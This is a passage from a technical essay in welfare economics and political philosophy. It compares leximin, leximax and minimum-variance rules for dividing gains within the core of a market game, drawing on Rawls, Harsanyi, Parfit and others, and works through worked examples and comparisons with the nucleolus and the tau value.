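All divisions in a core have the same total, so weak utilitarianism cannot rank them, and any tie-breaker that respects the axioms can be used to choose. Sakamoto writes that separability leaves only two rankings that are sensitive to distribution, leximin and a rule that ranks by total first and leximin second. But a rule that ranks by total first and variance second also satisfies all the axioms. When totals are equal, changing everyone's unit and zero point in the same way multiplies every variance by the same number, and people whose shares are unchanged add the same amount to both sums of squares, so neither affects the ranking. A rule that ranks by total first and favours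 a lower largest share second also satisfies the axioms. The theorem is therefore compatible with all three rules for choosing within a core.

Separating these rules takes a further condition. Sakamoto cites Kohei Kamaga, who singled out leximin and its total-first version by adding two conditions on transfers. One concerns composite transfers, such as the move from the leximax division to the leximin one, which reduces inequality near the bottom, increases it near the top and leaves the variance unchanged. The axiomatic case for leximin within a core therefore depends on judging that equality near the bottom matters more than equality near the top.

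### Harsanyi's objections

The economist John Harsanyi used a version of the original position before Rawls did and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. In his version, people choose a society as if they had an equal chance of occupying each position in it. Because they maximize expected utility, they choose the society with the highest average utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that Rawls reached a different answer only by giving the parties a bad decision rule.

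To show the problem with judging every option by its worst outcome, he imagines a choice between a tedious job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing New York is a poor job, and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash. Someone who follows the rule must stay in New York however unlikely the crash is, and could never cross a street.

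His other examples concern the difference principle itself. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle requires giving it to the second patient, who is worse off. In another example, an expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, however many students lose their places.

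Rawls (1974) insists in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and offers reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. If those reasons succeed, the plane example does not count against the difference principle, but the antibiotic example still does. Rawls also replied that maximin is a principle for large institutions and does not apply to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that scale is irrelevant to the examples, because a health service must also decide whether to spend scarce resources on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

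This second reply is a problem for leximin in market games. If it works, Rawls's arguments do not apply to a division among four traders, and if it fails, Harsanyi's examples remain objections.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what respect for persons requires. Rawls held that sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total treats them as mere means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to does not treat them as a means. He added that if it did, giving absolute priority to one person's minor need would be an even worse case of such treatment.

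Sen questioned how much Harsanyi's theorem proves. Harsanyi measures utility by the gambles people accept, and shows that social welfare must then be a sum of individual utilities. Sen imagines someone who thinks option $y$ gives two people welfare of 10 and 0, and $x$ gives them 5 and 2. The sum is higher for $y$, 10 to 7, but this person recommends $x$ because it is more equal. If the same person chose between gambles on which of the two people they would be, their choices might imply utilities of 10 and 0 for $y$ and 7 and 4 for $x$. The sum is now higher for $x$, 11 to 10. The theorem is satisfied, but only because these utilities already reflect the person's concern for equality.

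In the example market, the two theories give closer results than this dispute suggests. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four traders expects 42.5 in every core division, so Harsanyi's method can choose between divisions only if an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of money, maximizing average satisfaction gives v1 26.5, compared with 30 under leximin.

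### Finite priority

Harsanyi's examples count against giving the worst-off absolute priority, but one can still give them some priority. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this position the priority view in a 1991 lecture, and others now call it prioritarianism. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but the extra weight is finite, so a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small one to the worst-off. The antibiotic can therefore go to the patient who would recover.

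A finite weight also avoids sudden reversals in leximin's ranking. Leximin ranks (10.01, 11) above (10, 1000), but without the extra 0.01 it ranks (10, 1000) above (10, 11). Harsanyi and Sakamoto both object to this lack of continuity, because an arbitrarily small change in the lowest position can override everything else.

Economists express the priority view by adding up a function of each person's share that rises more slowly as the share grows, such as the logarithm. Maximizing the sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the shares. Unlike leximin, this approach takes into account how many people are affected. With ten copies of the pair u2–v2 in the example market, v1's share under the logarithmic rule falls from 26.5 to 15.6, because each dollar v1 gains requires ten buyers to each pay a richer seller a dollar more.

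A prioritarian can also reach the leximin division by using the function that counts each dollar double up to 30. But the weight must change at exactly 30, the amount leximin guarantees, and nobody knows that amount before solving the market. If the weight declines smoothly, the chosen division always differs from leximin, because lowering both leximin prices by a dollar moves money from a seller with 70 to a buyer with 30 at one end of the market, while the other changes nearly cancel out.

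Other compromises attach weights to ranks instead of amounts. In Sakamoto's example, the lowest of four positions has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. This rule ranks (10, 20, 90, 100) above (8, 30, 90, 100). If the two unaffected people have 1 and 0 instead of 90 and 100, it ranks (8, 30, 1, 0) above (10, 20, 1, 0), because the person with 10 is no longer at the bottom. The rule violates separability, as any such compromise must under the theorem of Deschamps and Gevers. Sakamoto thinks that someone who cares about relative inequality should welcome this. In the example market, these weights give the leximin division.

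Chen and Hooker describe threshold rules, which follow maximin until it reduces the total too much and then switch some people to a utilitarian criterion. These rules address the complaint that maximin wastes resources, but that complaint does not arise within a core.

### Losses to the middle

In Harsanyi's examples, leximin destroys a large gain for many people to produce a tiny gain for one. This cannot happen within a core, but leximin can still take a large amount from many people and give most of it to the rich.

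In the market with ten copies of the second pair, moving from the leximax division to the leximin division costs the buyers 165 in total. Of this, 15 goes to v1 and 150 goes to ten sellers who were already better off than the buyers paying them. The total payoff is unchanged, but v1 gains far less than the buyers lose, as can happen under Hammond's condition, and here the difference goes to the best-off. With a hundred copies, 1,500 would move from buyers to richer sellers for the same gain to v1.

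Rawls considered this kind of case. He hoped that advantages that help the worst-off would usually also help those in between, a relation he called "chain connection". It fails in the example market, where raising v1 from 15 to 30 lowers u2 from 45 to 30. Rawls would still maximize the expectations of the worst-off in such cases, because he thought the better-off should have no veto. That is easier to accept when the better-off are the ones who gain from an inequality than when they are people in the middle who lose from an inequality that benefits someone else.

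A defender of leximin can answer that u2 ends up no worse off than v1. The ten buyers also end at 30, and each would have to explain why getting 45 themselves matters more than raising v1 above 15. A prioritarian can reply that the ten buyers' combined losses may outweigh v1's gain.

### Equalizing within market claims

A rule that equalizes only as far as the core allows seems to treat market power in two ways. It lets u1 and v2 claim 110 because they could earn that much without the others, but it treats all remaining differences as a matter for equality. Dutta and Ray offer a way to combine the two in their model of selfish people who believe in equality. The people in their original position are already egalitarians working out how far they can apply their ethic, whereas Rawls uses the original position to derive a theory of justice. Dutta and Ray call the result a hybrid because it pursues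 equity within limits set by selfish threats.

On this reading, the core's constraints are facts about what people will tolerate and carry no moral weight. The combination is then coherent, but the constraints should include only threats that people would carry out. Dutta and Ray's constraint on breakaway groups would require u1 and v2 to split their 110 equally after leaving, so an agent with more than 55 would refuse to leave. A division that gives v2 56 and everyone else 38 would therefore be safe, although it lies outside the core, and the poorest agent would get 8 more than under leximin.

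The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar difficulty against Rawls. If talented people sincerely accept the difference principle, he asked, why do they demand extra pay before they will use their talents to benefit the worst-off? Dutta and Ray acknowledge the tension between social values and individual behaviour and assume it from the start.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that the justice of a distribution depends on its history. If people acquired their holdings justly and traded them voluntarily, the result is just, whatever its pattern. On this view, no core division that the traders reach by free bargaining needs correcting, including the corner where u2 and v1 get nothing. Shenoy and Martin list Nozick among the leading critics of the difference principle. He objected partly that Rawls asks too much of better-endowed people, who could instead cooperate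 only among themselves.

The core measures exactly that alternative. In the example market, all three equalizing rules give the stronger pair, u1 and v2, only the 110 they could earn together on their own, and the whole 60 that cooperation adds goes to u2 and v1. The stronger pair would do equally well staying or leaving. An entitlement theorist can fairly ask why the core should protect the pair's claim to the first 110 but give it no claim to the rest.

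Rawls's own theory fits market claims no better. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) examines Rawls's argument that the difference principle expresses reciprocity, with everyone's gains measured from an equal division of income and wealth. Rawls does not measure gains from people's situations in an unjust society, because past injustice would then give some of them more bargaining power. The core, however, depends on what people already own. If the background is unjust, a Rawlsian should distrust the limits the core sets. If the background is just, Rawls holds that any distribution is just if it results from people actually following fair rules. Neither case calls for a leximin adjustment of one market's prices.

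The second case assumes that the agents bargain or trade for themselves. Sometimes a cooperative, a platform or an arbitrator has to announce the division instead, so there is no procedure whose fairness could carry over to the outcome. Dutta and Ray's worker-run firm, for example, needs a rule for sharing the surplus before anyone knows who will produce how much. In such cases, the most convincing defence of choosing the leximin division within the core is their reading of the core as a limit on what a common rule can achieve.

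### What people choose in experiments

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, working with Cheryl Eavey, turned the original position into a laboratory experiment in the 1980s. Groups of five students studied four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible without letting anyone fall below a floor;
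- make the average as high as possible without letting the range of incomes exceed a limit.

Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each member to an income class in a distribution that fitted the chosen principle, and paid them accordingly. About four groups in five chose the highest average income with a floor on the lowest. Hardly any chose the difference principle, which makes the lowest income as high as possible.

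In a 2004 study by Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel, one of three participants chose between three divisions of money that all gave the chooser the same payment. In one version the payments were (9.4, 6.4, 2.6), (8.4, 6.4, 3.2) or (7.4, 6.4, 3.8), with the chooser in the middle. The first division has the largest total and the third gives the poorest person the most. About 40% chose the first and 37% the third. In another version, (16, 8, 5) had the largest total and also gave the poorest person the most, while (10, 8, 1) brought the chooser much closer to the richest person. About 70% chose (16, 8, 5). Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total and for the poorest person explained the choices better than a dislike of unequal payments.

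Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that the result depended on who took part. Students of economics and business were much more willing than other people to give up equality for a larger total. The original experiment had drawn heavily on such students.

A larger study from 2023, by Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues, found more support for putting the worst-off first. In five experiments with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group gather resources. Those who did not know their position in the group chose to help the worst-off member more often than those who knew it, and attitudes to risk did not explain the difference.

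These experiments mostly make people choose between a higher minimum and a larger total, a choice that cannot arise within a core because every core division has the same total. The students who preferred a larger total would therefore not have that reason to oppose leximin there. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to maximize the average subject to a floor, but the average is also the same in every core division, so only the floor can matter. In the example market, a floor of 25 leaves many divisions open, a floor of 30 leaves only the leximin division, and a higher floor is impossible. People who want a decent minimum, but not necessarily the highest possible one, could set the floor at 25 and choose among the remaining divisions on other grounds.

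## What is the case for and against restraining the best-off or reducing variance?

The arguments for helping the worst-off first give little support to leximax or minimum variance. Leximax lowers the largest share first, so defending it requires a reason why it matters how much the best-off have. Minimum variance depends on every gap between shares, so defending it requires a reason why gaps matter even between people who are all well off. No philosopher seems to have defended leximax itself as a principle of justice. Its advocates are game theorists, and the nearest philosophical arguments support something weaker.

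### Ceilings on wealth

Robeyns (2023), in *Having Too Much*, defends "limitarianism", the view that nobody should have more resources than they need to flourish fully. She calls anything above that line "surplus money". She objects to it on the grounds of political equality and meeting urgent needs, without assuming that wealth is bad in itself. She would probably not object to it in a world where political equality was secure and urgent needs were already met.

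Her argument from political equality starts from the fact that the rich lose almost nothing by spending surplus money on politics, while a poor person who spends the same amount may go without food. Following the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, she describes four ways money becomes political power. Donors can fund politicians who then feel indebted to them. They can influence who gets onto the ballot. They can buy media outlets, lobbyists and research that shape opinion. Owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government passes laws they dislike.

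These arguments support a ceiling on shares, which does not rank the divisions that respect it. In the example market, a ceiling of 100 would allow the whole core. A ceiling of 50 would allow none of it, because u1 and v2 must get at least 110 together. A ceiling of 60 would allow the leximax division, where the largest share is 55, but also others in which v1 gets anything from 10 to 20. Leximax, by contrast, prefers a largest share of 55 to one of 56 wherever the ceiling is set. In *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds*, Harel Ben Shahar criticises Robeyns's absolute ceiling and proposes a relative one, but that does not rank the divisions within it either. If nobody could have more than one and a half times the average share, the limit in the example market would be 63.75, which excludes the leximin division and allows the other two.

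Limitarianism also concerns a person's total wealth, and the agent who gains most from one market may be poor. The argument from urgent needs even counts against leximax in the example market, where v1 gets half as much under leximax as under leximin.

The argument from power, that a larger fortune buys more influence, does not clearly support a strict ordering from the top, because influence also depends on how far ahead someone is and how weak the others are. Leximax ranks (15, 45, 55, 55) above (38, 38, 38, 56) because its largest share is 55 rather than 56. Someone worried about domination would more likely prefer the second list, where nobody is far enough behind to depend on the others. Robeyns also considers the objection that the real problem is using an advantage in one sphere of life to gain one in another. If that is right, limits on political donations would address the problem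 more directly than a change in house prices.

### Complaints against the best-off

The philosopher Larry Temkin comes closer to leximax. In his work of 1986 and 1993, inequality consists of the complaints that worse-off people have about their position. Unlike envy, a complaint exists whether or not the person feels it. Temkin considers measuring it against the best-off person, everyone better off, or the average. Complaints can then be added up as they are, or with more weight on the larger ones.

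Cowell and Ebert (2004), in *Complaints and inequality*, turn the version that refers to the best-off person into a family of inequality measures. With shares in ascending order, $x_{(n)}$ as the largest, positive weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and a number $\varepsilon$ that sets how sensitive the measure is to large complaints, the measure is

$$T=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} w_k\,\big(x_{(n)}-x_{(k)}\big)^{\varepsilon}\Big]^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

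In the simplest case $\varepsilon=1$ and all the weights are equal. The sum of the complaints is then

$$\sum_{k}\big(x_{(n)}-x_{(k)}\big)=n\,x_{(n)}-v(N).$$

Every core division has the same total $v(N)$, so the complaints are smallest exactly when the largest share is smallest. Leximax starts by minimizing the largest share, and this connection to complaints is the best philosophical support for the rule.

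But once the largest share is fixed, the simple sum of complaints no longer changes, so it gives no reason to lower the second-largest share next. Temkin's alternative of giving more weight to larger complaints breaks such ties, but sometimes in the opposite direction from leximax. Suppose four people share 36 and the largest share is 12. Leximax ranks (4, 10, 10, 12) above (6, 7, 11, 12) because 10 is less than 11. The complaints against the best-off person are 8, 2 and 2 in the first list and 6, 5 and 1 in the second. Their squares total 72 and 62, so the second list is better by this measure. Giving more weight to larger complaints favors raising the smallest shares once the largest share is fixed, and may do so even before then.

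Cowell and Ebert also allow $\varepsilon$ to be zero or negative, for people who think inequality means one person being richer than everyone else. The measure then falls to zero as the second-richest person catches up with the richest. By this measure, the core division (70, 30, 0, 70) would have no inequality, although v1 gets nothing.

The other standards lead to different divisions. The table lists the core divisions of the example market that minimize each kind of complaint. All of them lie on the long edge of the core, so u1's share is enough to identify each one.

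| How complaints are counted | u1's share | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Against the best-off, added up | 55 | Leximax |
| Against the average, added up | 42.5 to 52.5 | Includes minimum variance |
| Against everyone better off, added up | 40 to 55 | All three |
| Against everyone better off, squared and added up | 47.5 | Minimum variance |

Temkin's approach therefore supports leximax only if one accepts the best-off person as the right standard. That standard is open to question here, because v1 is disadvantaged relative to u2 as much as to v2.

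### Variance as a measure of inequality

Economists have used variance to describe unequal incomes for longer than they have used leximax, and they have disagreed about variance on several points. It respects the transfer principle, which Cowell and Ebert trace to Arthur Pigou's 1912 work on two people and Hugh Dalton's 1920 extension to any number of people. Cowell and Ebert report that in experiments many people accept Pigou's version but reject some of the judgements that follow from Dalton's.

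Variance does not change when everyone gains the same amount, but Dalton held that equal additions to all incomes reduce inequality. In his view, a gap of 10 matters less between people with 1,000 than between people with 20.

Amartya Sen, in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality*, objected that variance depends on the average income. Shares of 1 and 3 have a variance of 1, and shares of 100 and 104 have a variance of 4, though the second pair is far more equal in proportion. Variance also depends on the unit of account, since counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 10,000. These problems don't affect the choice within one core, but they matter to a platform comparing how equal two markets are. It should use the coefficient of variation or state that it is measuring absolute gaps.

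A further advantage is that variance splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. If group $g$ has $n_g$ members, mean $m_g$ and variance $V_g$, and $m$ is the overall mean, then

$$V=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}V_g+\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(m_g-m)^2 .$$

The Gini coefficient, the best-known inequality measure, does not generally split in this way.

In the example market, the two matched pairs have average shares of 35 and 50 in every core division. This inequality between the pairs contributes 56.25 to the variance, and no rule can reduce it. The variance can also be calculated by grouping people into buyers and sellers. On the long edge of the core, the buyers' shares are always 10 apart and the sellers' shares 40 apart, which contributes 212.5 to the variance. Only the gap between the two sides' averages can change, so minimum variance gives both sides the same total. Leximin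 gives buyers an average of 35 and sellers 50, and leximax does the reverse. Someone who thinks that neither side of a market should do better than the other has a direct reason to choose minimum variance here.

### Gaps among the rich

The most common complaint about variance is that it treats a gap between two rich people like an equal gap between two poor ones. Anthony Atkinson raised this point in 1970 about measures based on squared deviations. He argued that every inequality measure depends on a judgement about whose gains matter most, and that economists should make it openly.

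A defender of minimizing variance can answer that this is what caring about equality means. If gaps between people are what matters, the gap between 60 and 70 matters as much as the gap between 10 and 20. Anyone who finds the second gap more urgent is probably worried that someone has only 10, which is a concern about poverty that leximin or a prioritarian rule serves better.

This answer works only for people who judge gaps in absolute terms. Someone who compares ratios can conclude, without appealing to poverty, that the gap between 10 and 20 is more unequal than the gap between 60 and 70, because 20 is twice as much as 10 while 70 is only a sixth more than 60. For that person, variance is a poor measure of inequality itself.

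Sen also questioned why a measure should compare people with the mean when they could be compared with one another. For variance the two come to the same thing, because

$$\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2=n^2V .$$

In the minimum variance division of the example market, the six gaps between pairs of agents are 10, 15, 15, 25, 25 and 40. Their squares add up to 3,400, which is 16 times the variance of 212.5. Minimizing the variance therefore also minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between agents, so the rule can be defended without reference to the average.

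This reading also helps with an objection by Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes to the transfer principle, which Chen and Hooker report. A transfer narrows the gap between the two people involved but can widen the gaps between them and others. If someone with 70 gives 10 to someone with 50 and two other people have 30 each, the recipient moves further ahead of those two. But the donor's lead over them shrinks, and so does the gap between donor and recipient. The sum of squared gaps falls from 4,400 to 3,600, so the narrowing outweighs the widening.

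Squaring the gaps is harder to justify. The unsquared gaps sum to 130 everywhere between the leximin and leximax divisions, so choosing among those divisions requires some extra penalty on large gaps. In the example market, any penalty that grows faster than the gap leads to the same division, because the market is symmetric around it. In other markets, squaring and cubing the gaps can give different results, and a concern for equality gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

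Chen and Hooker regard inequality measures as suitable when an equal distribution is the main goal and efficiency can be set aside, as it always can within a core. They also warn that equality and fairness are different ideas, and variance measures only equality.

### A small case that separates the rules

A test of the three rules needs at least four agents, because with three they always choose the same division. If agents 1 and 2 can earn 7 of a total of 12 as a pair, agent 3 can get at most 5. Every condition on a pair is therefore a ceiling for the third agent, and the core only sets a floor and a ceiling on each agent's share. The most equal division gives every agent the same level, except those whose ceiling is lower or whose floor is higher. Any other core division takes from agents at or below that level and gives to agents at or above it, so all three rules choose the most equal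 one.

The smallest test therefore needs four agents. In the game described earlier, four agents earn 12 together, and agent 1 can earn 7 with either agent 2 or agent 3.

| | Leximin | Minimum variance | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of agents 1 to 4 | 4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 |
| Complaints against the best-off | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of gaps between pairs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
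| Sum of squared gaps | 12 | 8 | 12 |

The sums of the gaps and of their squares are the same under leximin and leximax, so the choice between those two depends on whether it is worse for one person to be far above the others or far below them. The argument from political power is weak in a group that shares 12. Agent 4's share under leximax is harder to defend, because agents 2, 3 and 4 are equally necessary. The total falls from 12 to 7 if any one of them leaves. Leximin gives all three the same amount, while leximax gives agents 2 and 3 more than twice as much as agent 4, only because agent 1 could pair up with them.

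The case for leximax is stronger when the total can grow, as in the example market. If the four agents can earn 14 together, all three rules choose equal shares of 3.5, which leaves agent 1 with less than before under leximin and minimum variance but not under leximax. *Monotonicity and egalitarianism* also proves a stronger property for leximax in egalitarian stable games, that if the worth of any single group rises, no member of that group ends up with less.

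### The levelling-down objection

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, raises a general objection to valuing equality for its own sake, which he calls the levelling-down objection. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, then removing the inequality is an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. On this view, if some people are blind and others can see, blinding the sighted would be in one way better, even though it helps nobody.

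Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they can reply that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply because a theory with plausible verdicts can still be implausible in what it counts as a reason. He thinks nothing about levelling down is good. Persson (2008), in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism*, raises the objection against prioritarianism, Parfit's alternative. Parfit notes that some egalitarians avoid the objection. They hold that inequality is unjust only when it results from how people treat one another, and that the worse-off have a claim to rise to the level of others but no claim to bring others down.

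Leximax and minimum variance are both open to the levelling-down objection when they rank divisions with different totals. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at 199 and half at 200. Everyone is better off in the second world, but leximax ranks it lower because its largest share is higher, and minimum variance ranks it lower because its shares are unequal. Leximin ranks it higher because its smallest share is larger.

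The objection that restraining the best-off may benefit nobody does not apply within the core, because every core division shares out the same total. A weaker objection is that what the best-off lose need not go to anyone poor.

### When agents invest before the division

The protection depends on a fixed total. If agents decide how much to invest before the rule divides the gains, the rule can change the total. Economists call the underlying difficulty the hold-up problem, in which someone who has already paid for an improvement has to share its benefits with a partner who did not.

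*Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in Large Economies* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 2000) gives an example with two buyers and two sellers. Each agent has a quality of 2 or 3, and a pair's gain is the product of its qualities. At first, buyer 1 and seller 1 have quality 2, and buyer 2 and seller 2 have quality 3. The pairs gain 4 and 9. Splitting each gain evenly is stable, and all three rules choose this division, so seller 1 gets 2. If seller 1 raises their quality to 3, the first pair gains 6 and the total rises from 13 to 15. The two sellers are now identical, so stability requires them to get the same amount.

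| Rule | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Minimum variance | 2.25 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| Leximax | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The improvement is worth 2 to the market. Under leximin, seller 1 won't make it if it costs between 1 and 2, even though the market would gain more than the cost. Under leximax, seller 1 will make it even if it costs 2.25, because part of the return comes out of buyer 1's share. Cole and colleagues use this last division, without connecting it to leximax, to show that a stable rule can cause too much investment. Seller 1 has the right incentive only if each seller gets 4 after the improvement, and none of the three rules gives them that.

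In the example market, the rules discourage different agents from becoming more valuable. Suppose one agent can become worth 10 more to any partner, which raises the total from 170 to 180. The table shows how much of the 10 that agent keeps.

| Rule | u1 or v2 invests | u2 or v1 invests |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 10 | 5 |
| Minimum variance | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Leximax | 5 | 10 |

Leximin gives the full return on an improvement to the two agents who can threaten to trade with each other, and only half to the two it was meant to help. Leximax does the reverse. Minimum variance gives all four the same share. If the improvement costs 6, any of the four will make it under minimum variance. If it costs 8, none of them will, but two of the four will under each of the other rules.

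This brings back levelling down. Suppose u1 could make the improvement at a cost of 8. Under leximax u1 would keep only 5 of the 10, so u1 does not invest, and the shares stay at (55, 45, 15, 55). If u1 invested and kept all 10, the shares after costs would be (57, 45, 15, 55), and the division would still be stable. Leximax therefore leaves u1 worse off by 2 and nobody better off. Yet leximax ranks the outcome without the investment higher, because its largest share is 55 instead of 57. Variance ranks the two outcomes the same way.

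Leximin causes a similar waste when v1 is the one who could invest. The shares stay at (40, 30, 30, 70) when (40, 30, 32, 70) was possible after costs. But leximin ranks the second list higher, so its supporters have a reason to change how the rule works, for example by repaying investment costs before dividing the rest. Supporters of leximax who judge only by the largest share have no such reason unless they also care about the total.

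Rules that don't equalize have the same problems. *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in a Finite Economy* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 2000) proves that every such market has a stable division that supports efficient investment, but that a rule fixed in advance will usually fail to support it. The problem disappears if agents can sign contracts before investing. It shrinks when there are very many agents, because no one's choice affects what the others earn, but whole groups can still invest too little when each person expects the others to.

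### When agents can stay away

A rule can also affect who takes part. Without v2, the example market would earn 70 from the pair u1–v1, and they would get 35 each under all three rules. When v2 joins, v1's share falls under every rule, which gives v1 a reason to keep v2 out. That reason is strongest under leximax, where v1's share drops to 15.

*Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* identifies the games in which a rule can choose egalitarian core divisions without anyone losing when a newcomer arrives. These include all convex games, but usually not markets with rivals on the same side. In the glove market, for example, Carol's arrival leaves Bob with nothing under any rule that chooses from the core.

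High earners may also leave for opportunities that the game does not include. Suppose v2 could earn 60 in another town. Leximin and minimum variance give v2 more than that, but leximax gives only 55, so v2 leaves. The remaining three earn 70 in total, and u2, who had 45, gets nothing. If the 60 had been included as v2's own worth, leximax would have chosen (50, 40, 20, 60) and v2 would have stayed. A core division removes the incentive to leave only for alternatives included in the worths. If some are missing, leximax leaves the best-off the smallest margin of the three rules.

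## How do the rules compare with other ways of choosing within the core?

In the example market, leximin, leximax and minimum variance all give u1 and v2 exactly the 110 they could earn together, so if the pair could really earn 111, none of the three divisions would be stable. Other ways of choosing within the core have different aims, such as leaving every group a margin or paying agents for what they add. The table compares four of them with the three rules.

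| Way of choosing | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Minimum variance | 47.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 40 |
| Leximax | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Midpoint of the extreme points | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Largest product | 43.5 | 33.5 | 26.5 | 66.5 | 40 |
| Shapley value (not stable) | 48.3 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 |

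### The nucleolus

A group's surplus is what its members receive together beyond the group's worth. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division chosen by applying leximin to the surpluses of all groups, listed from smallest to largest. It is always unique, and it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty.

In the example market, the matched pairs u1–v1 and u2–v2 have zero surplus in every core division, so they cannot affect the choice. The groups that matter next are u2 alone, v1 alone and the pair u1–v2. Their surpluses are u2's share, v1's share and whatever u1 and v2 together get above 110, and these always total 60. The smallest of the three is largest when each is 20, which gives (50, 20, 20, 80). Every other group then has a surplus of at least 20.

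The nucleolus gives u1 and v2 a third of the 60 gained when all four cooperate, while the three equalizing rules give them none of it. Someone who thinks the stronger pair deserves part of that gain will find the nucleolus fairer. It also makes the division sturdier, since u1 and v2 would stay even if their gain as a pair turned out to be 129.

The drawback of the nucleolus is that it gives a less equal division than leximin or minimum variance, both of which Lorenz-dominate it. From the poorest agent upwards, the running totals of payoffs are 20, 40 and 90 under the nucleolus and 30, 60 and 100 under leximin. Leximax does not Lorenz-dominate the nucleolus, because it gives v1 only 15, less than the nucleolus does.

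The nucleolus can also depart from equal sharing when equal sharing is stable. If u1 and v2 could gain only 85 together, the three equalizing rules would all split each pair's gain evenly, giving (35, 50, 35, 50). The nucleolus would give about (41.7, 28.3, 28.3, 71.7), because u1 and v2 have alternative partners and the other two do not. It also leaves weaker agents with less of the return when they invest. If u2 becomes worth 10 more to any partner, u2 keeps 3.3 of the 10 under the nucleolus, compared with 5 under leximin.

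Vazirani objects that the least core, the first step towards the nucleolus, ignores group size, although a small surplus means something different for two people than for half the market. A known variant divides each group's surplus by its number of members. In the example market, this variant gives (47.5, 22.5, 22.5, 77.5), which is slightly more equal but still far from the leximin division.

### The midpoint of the extreme points

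Gerald Thompson proposed the "fair division point", which is halfway between the buyers' best core division and the sellers' best. Here these two divisions are (70, 60, 0, 40) and (10, 0, 60, 100), so the midpoint is (40, 30, 30, 70). Each agent gets the average of the least and the most they could receive in the core.

Núñez and Rafels proved that in assignment games this point equals the tau value, a compromise between an upper and a lower claim for each agent. An agent's upper claim is the amount the market would lose if they left. Their lower claim is the most they could keep by forming a group and paying the other members their upper claims. In the example market the upper claims are (70, 60, 60, 100), which add up to 290, and the lower claims are (10, 0, 0, 40), which add up to 50. The tau value is the division on the line between them that adds up to 170, so it is halfway.

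The midpoint matches leximin here because u2 and v1, the two poorest agents, have the same range, from 0 to 60. In the version where u1 and v2 can gain only 85, the midpoint is (35, 42.5, 35, 57.5), although the more equal division (35, 50, 35, 50) is also stable. Agent v2 gets at least 15 in every stable division of that market because u1 is a possible partner, and this minimum raises v2's midpoint payoff.

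*Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market* treats the tau value as the fair payoff and studies how it responds when one agent's valuations change. It starts from an earlier result that the tau value is pairwise monotonic, meaning that if one buyer–seller pair's gain rises and all others stay the same, neither partner's share falls. A pair therefore never has a reason to hide that it can gain more together.

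### Two uses of Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash's solution for two bargainers maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if talks failed. We can apply it to all four agents at once, with zero as each agent's fallback and the choice restricted to the core. It then gives about (43.5, 33.5, 26.5, 66.5), which is the power family's division at $p=0$.

Applied inside each matched pair, with the partners' other options as fallbacks, the same formula gives a different result. Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, define an agent's alternative as the most they could get by offering someone else's partner the same amount that person has now. With $w_{ik}$ for the gain of $i$ and $k$, it is

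$$\alpha_i=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{k}\,(w_{ik}-x_k)\Big\},$$

where $k$ ranges over everyone except $i$'s current partner. An outcome is balanced if it is stable and each pair gives both partners their alternatives and splits the rest equally. The only balanced outcome in the example market is (50, 20, 20, 80), the nucleolus. Since v2 has 80, u1's alternative is 30, and v1 has none. That leaves 40 of their 70 to split, so u1 gets 50 and v1 gets 20. Agent v2's alternative is 110 − 50 = 60, u2 has none, and the remaining 40 of their 100 again splits equally.

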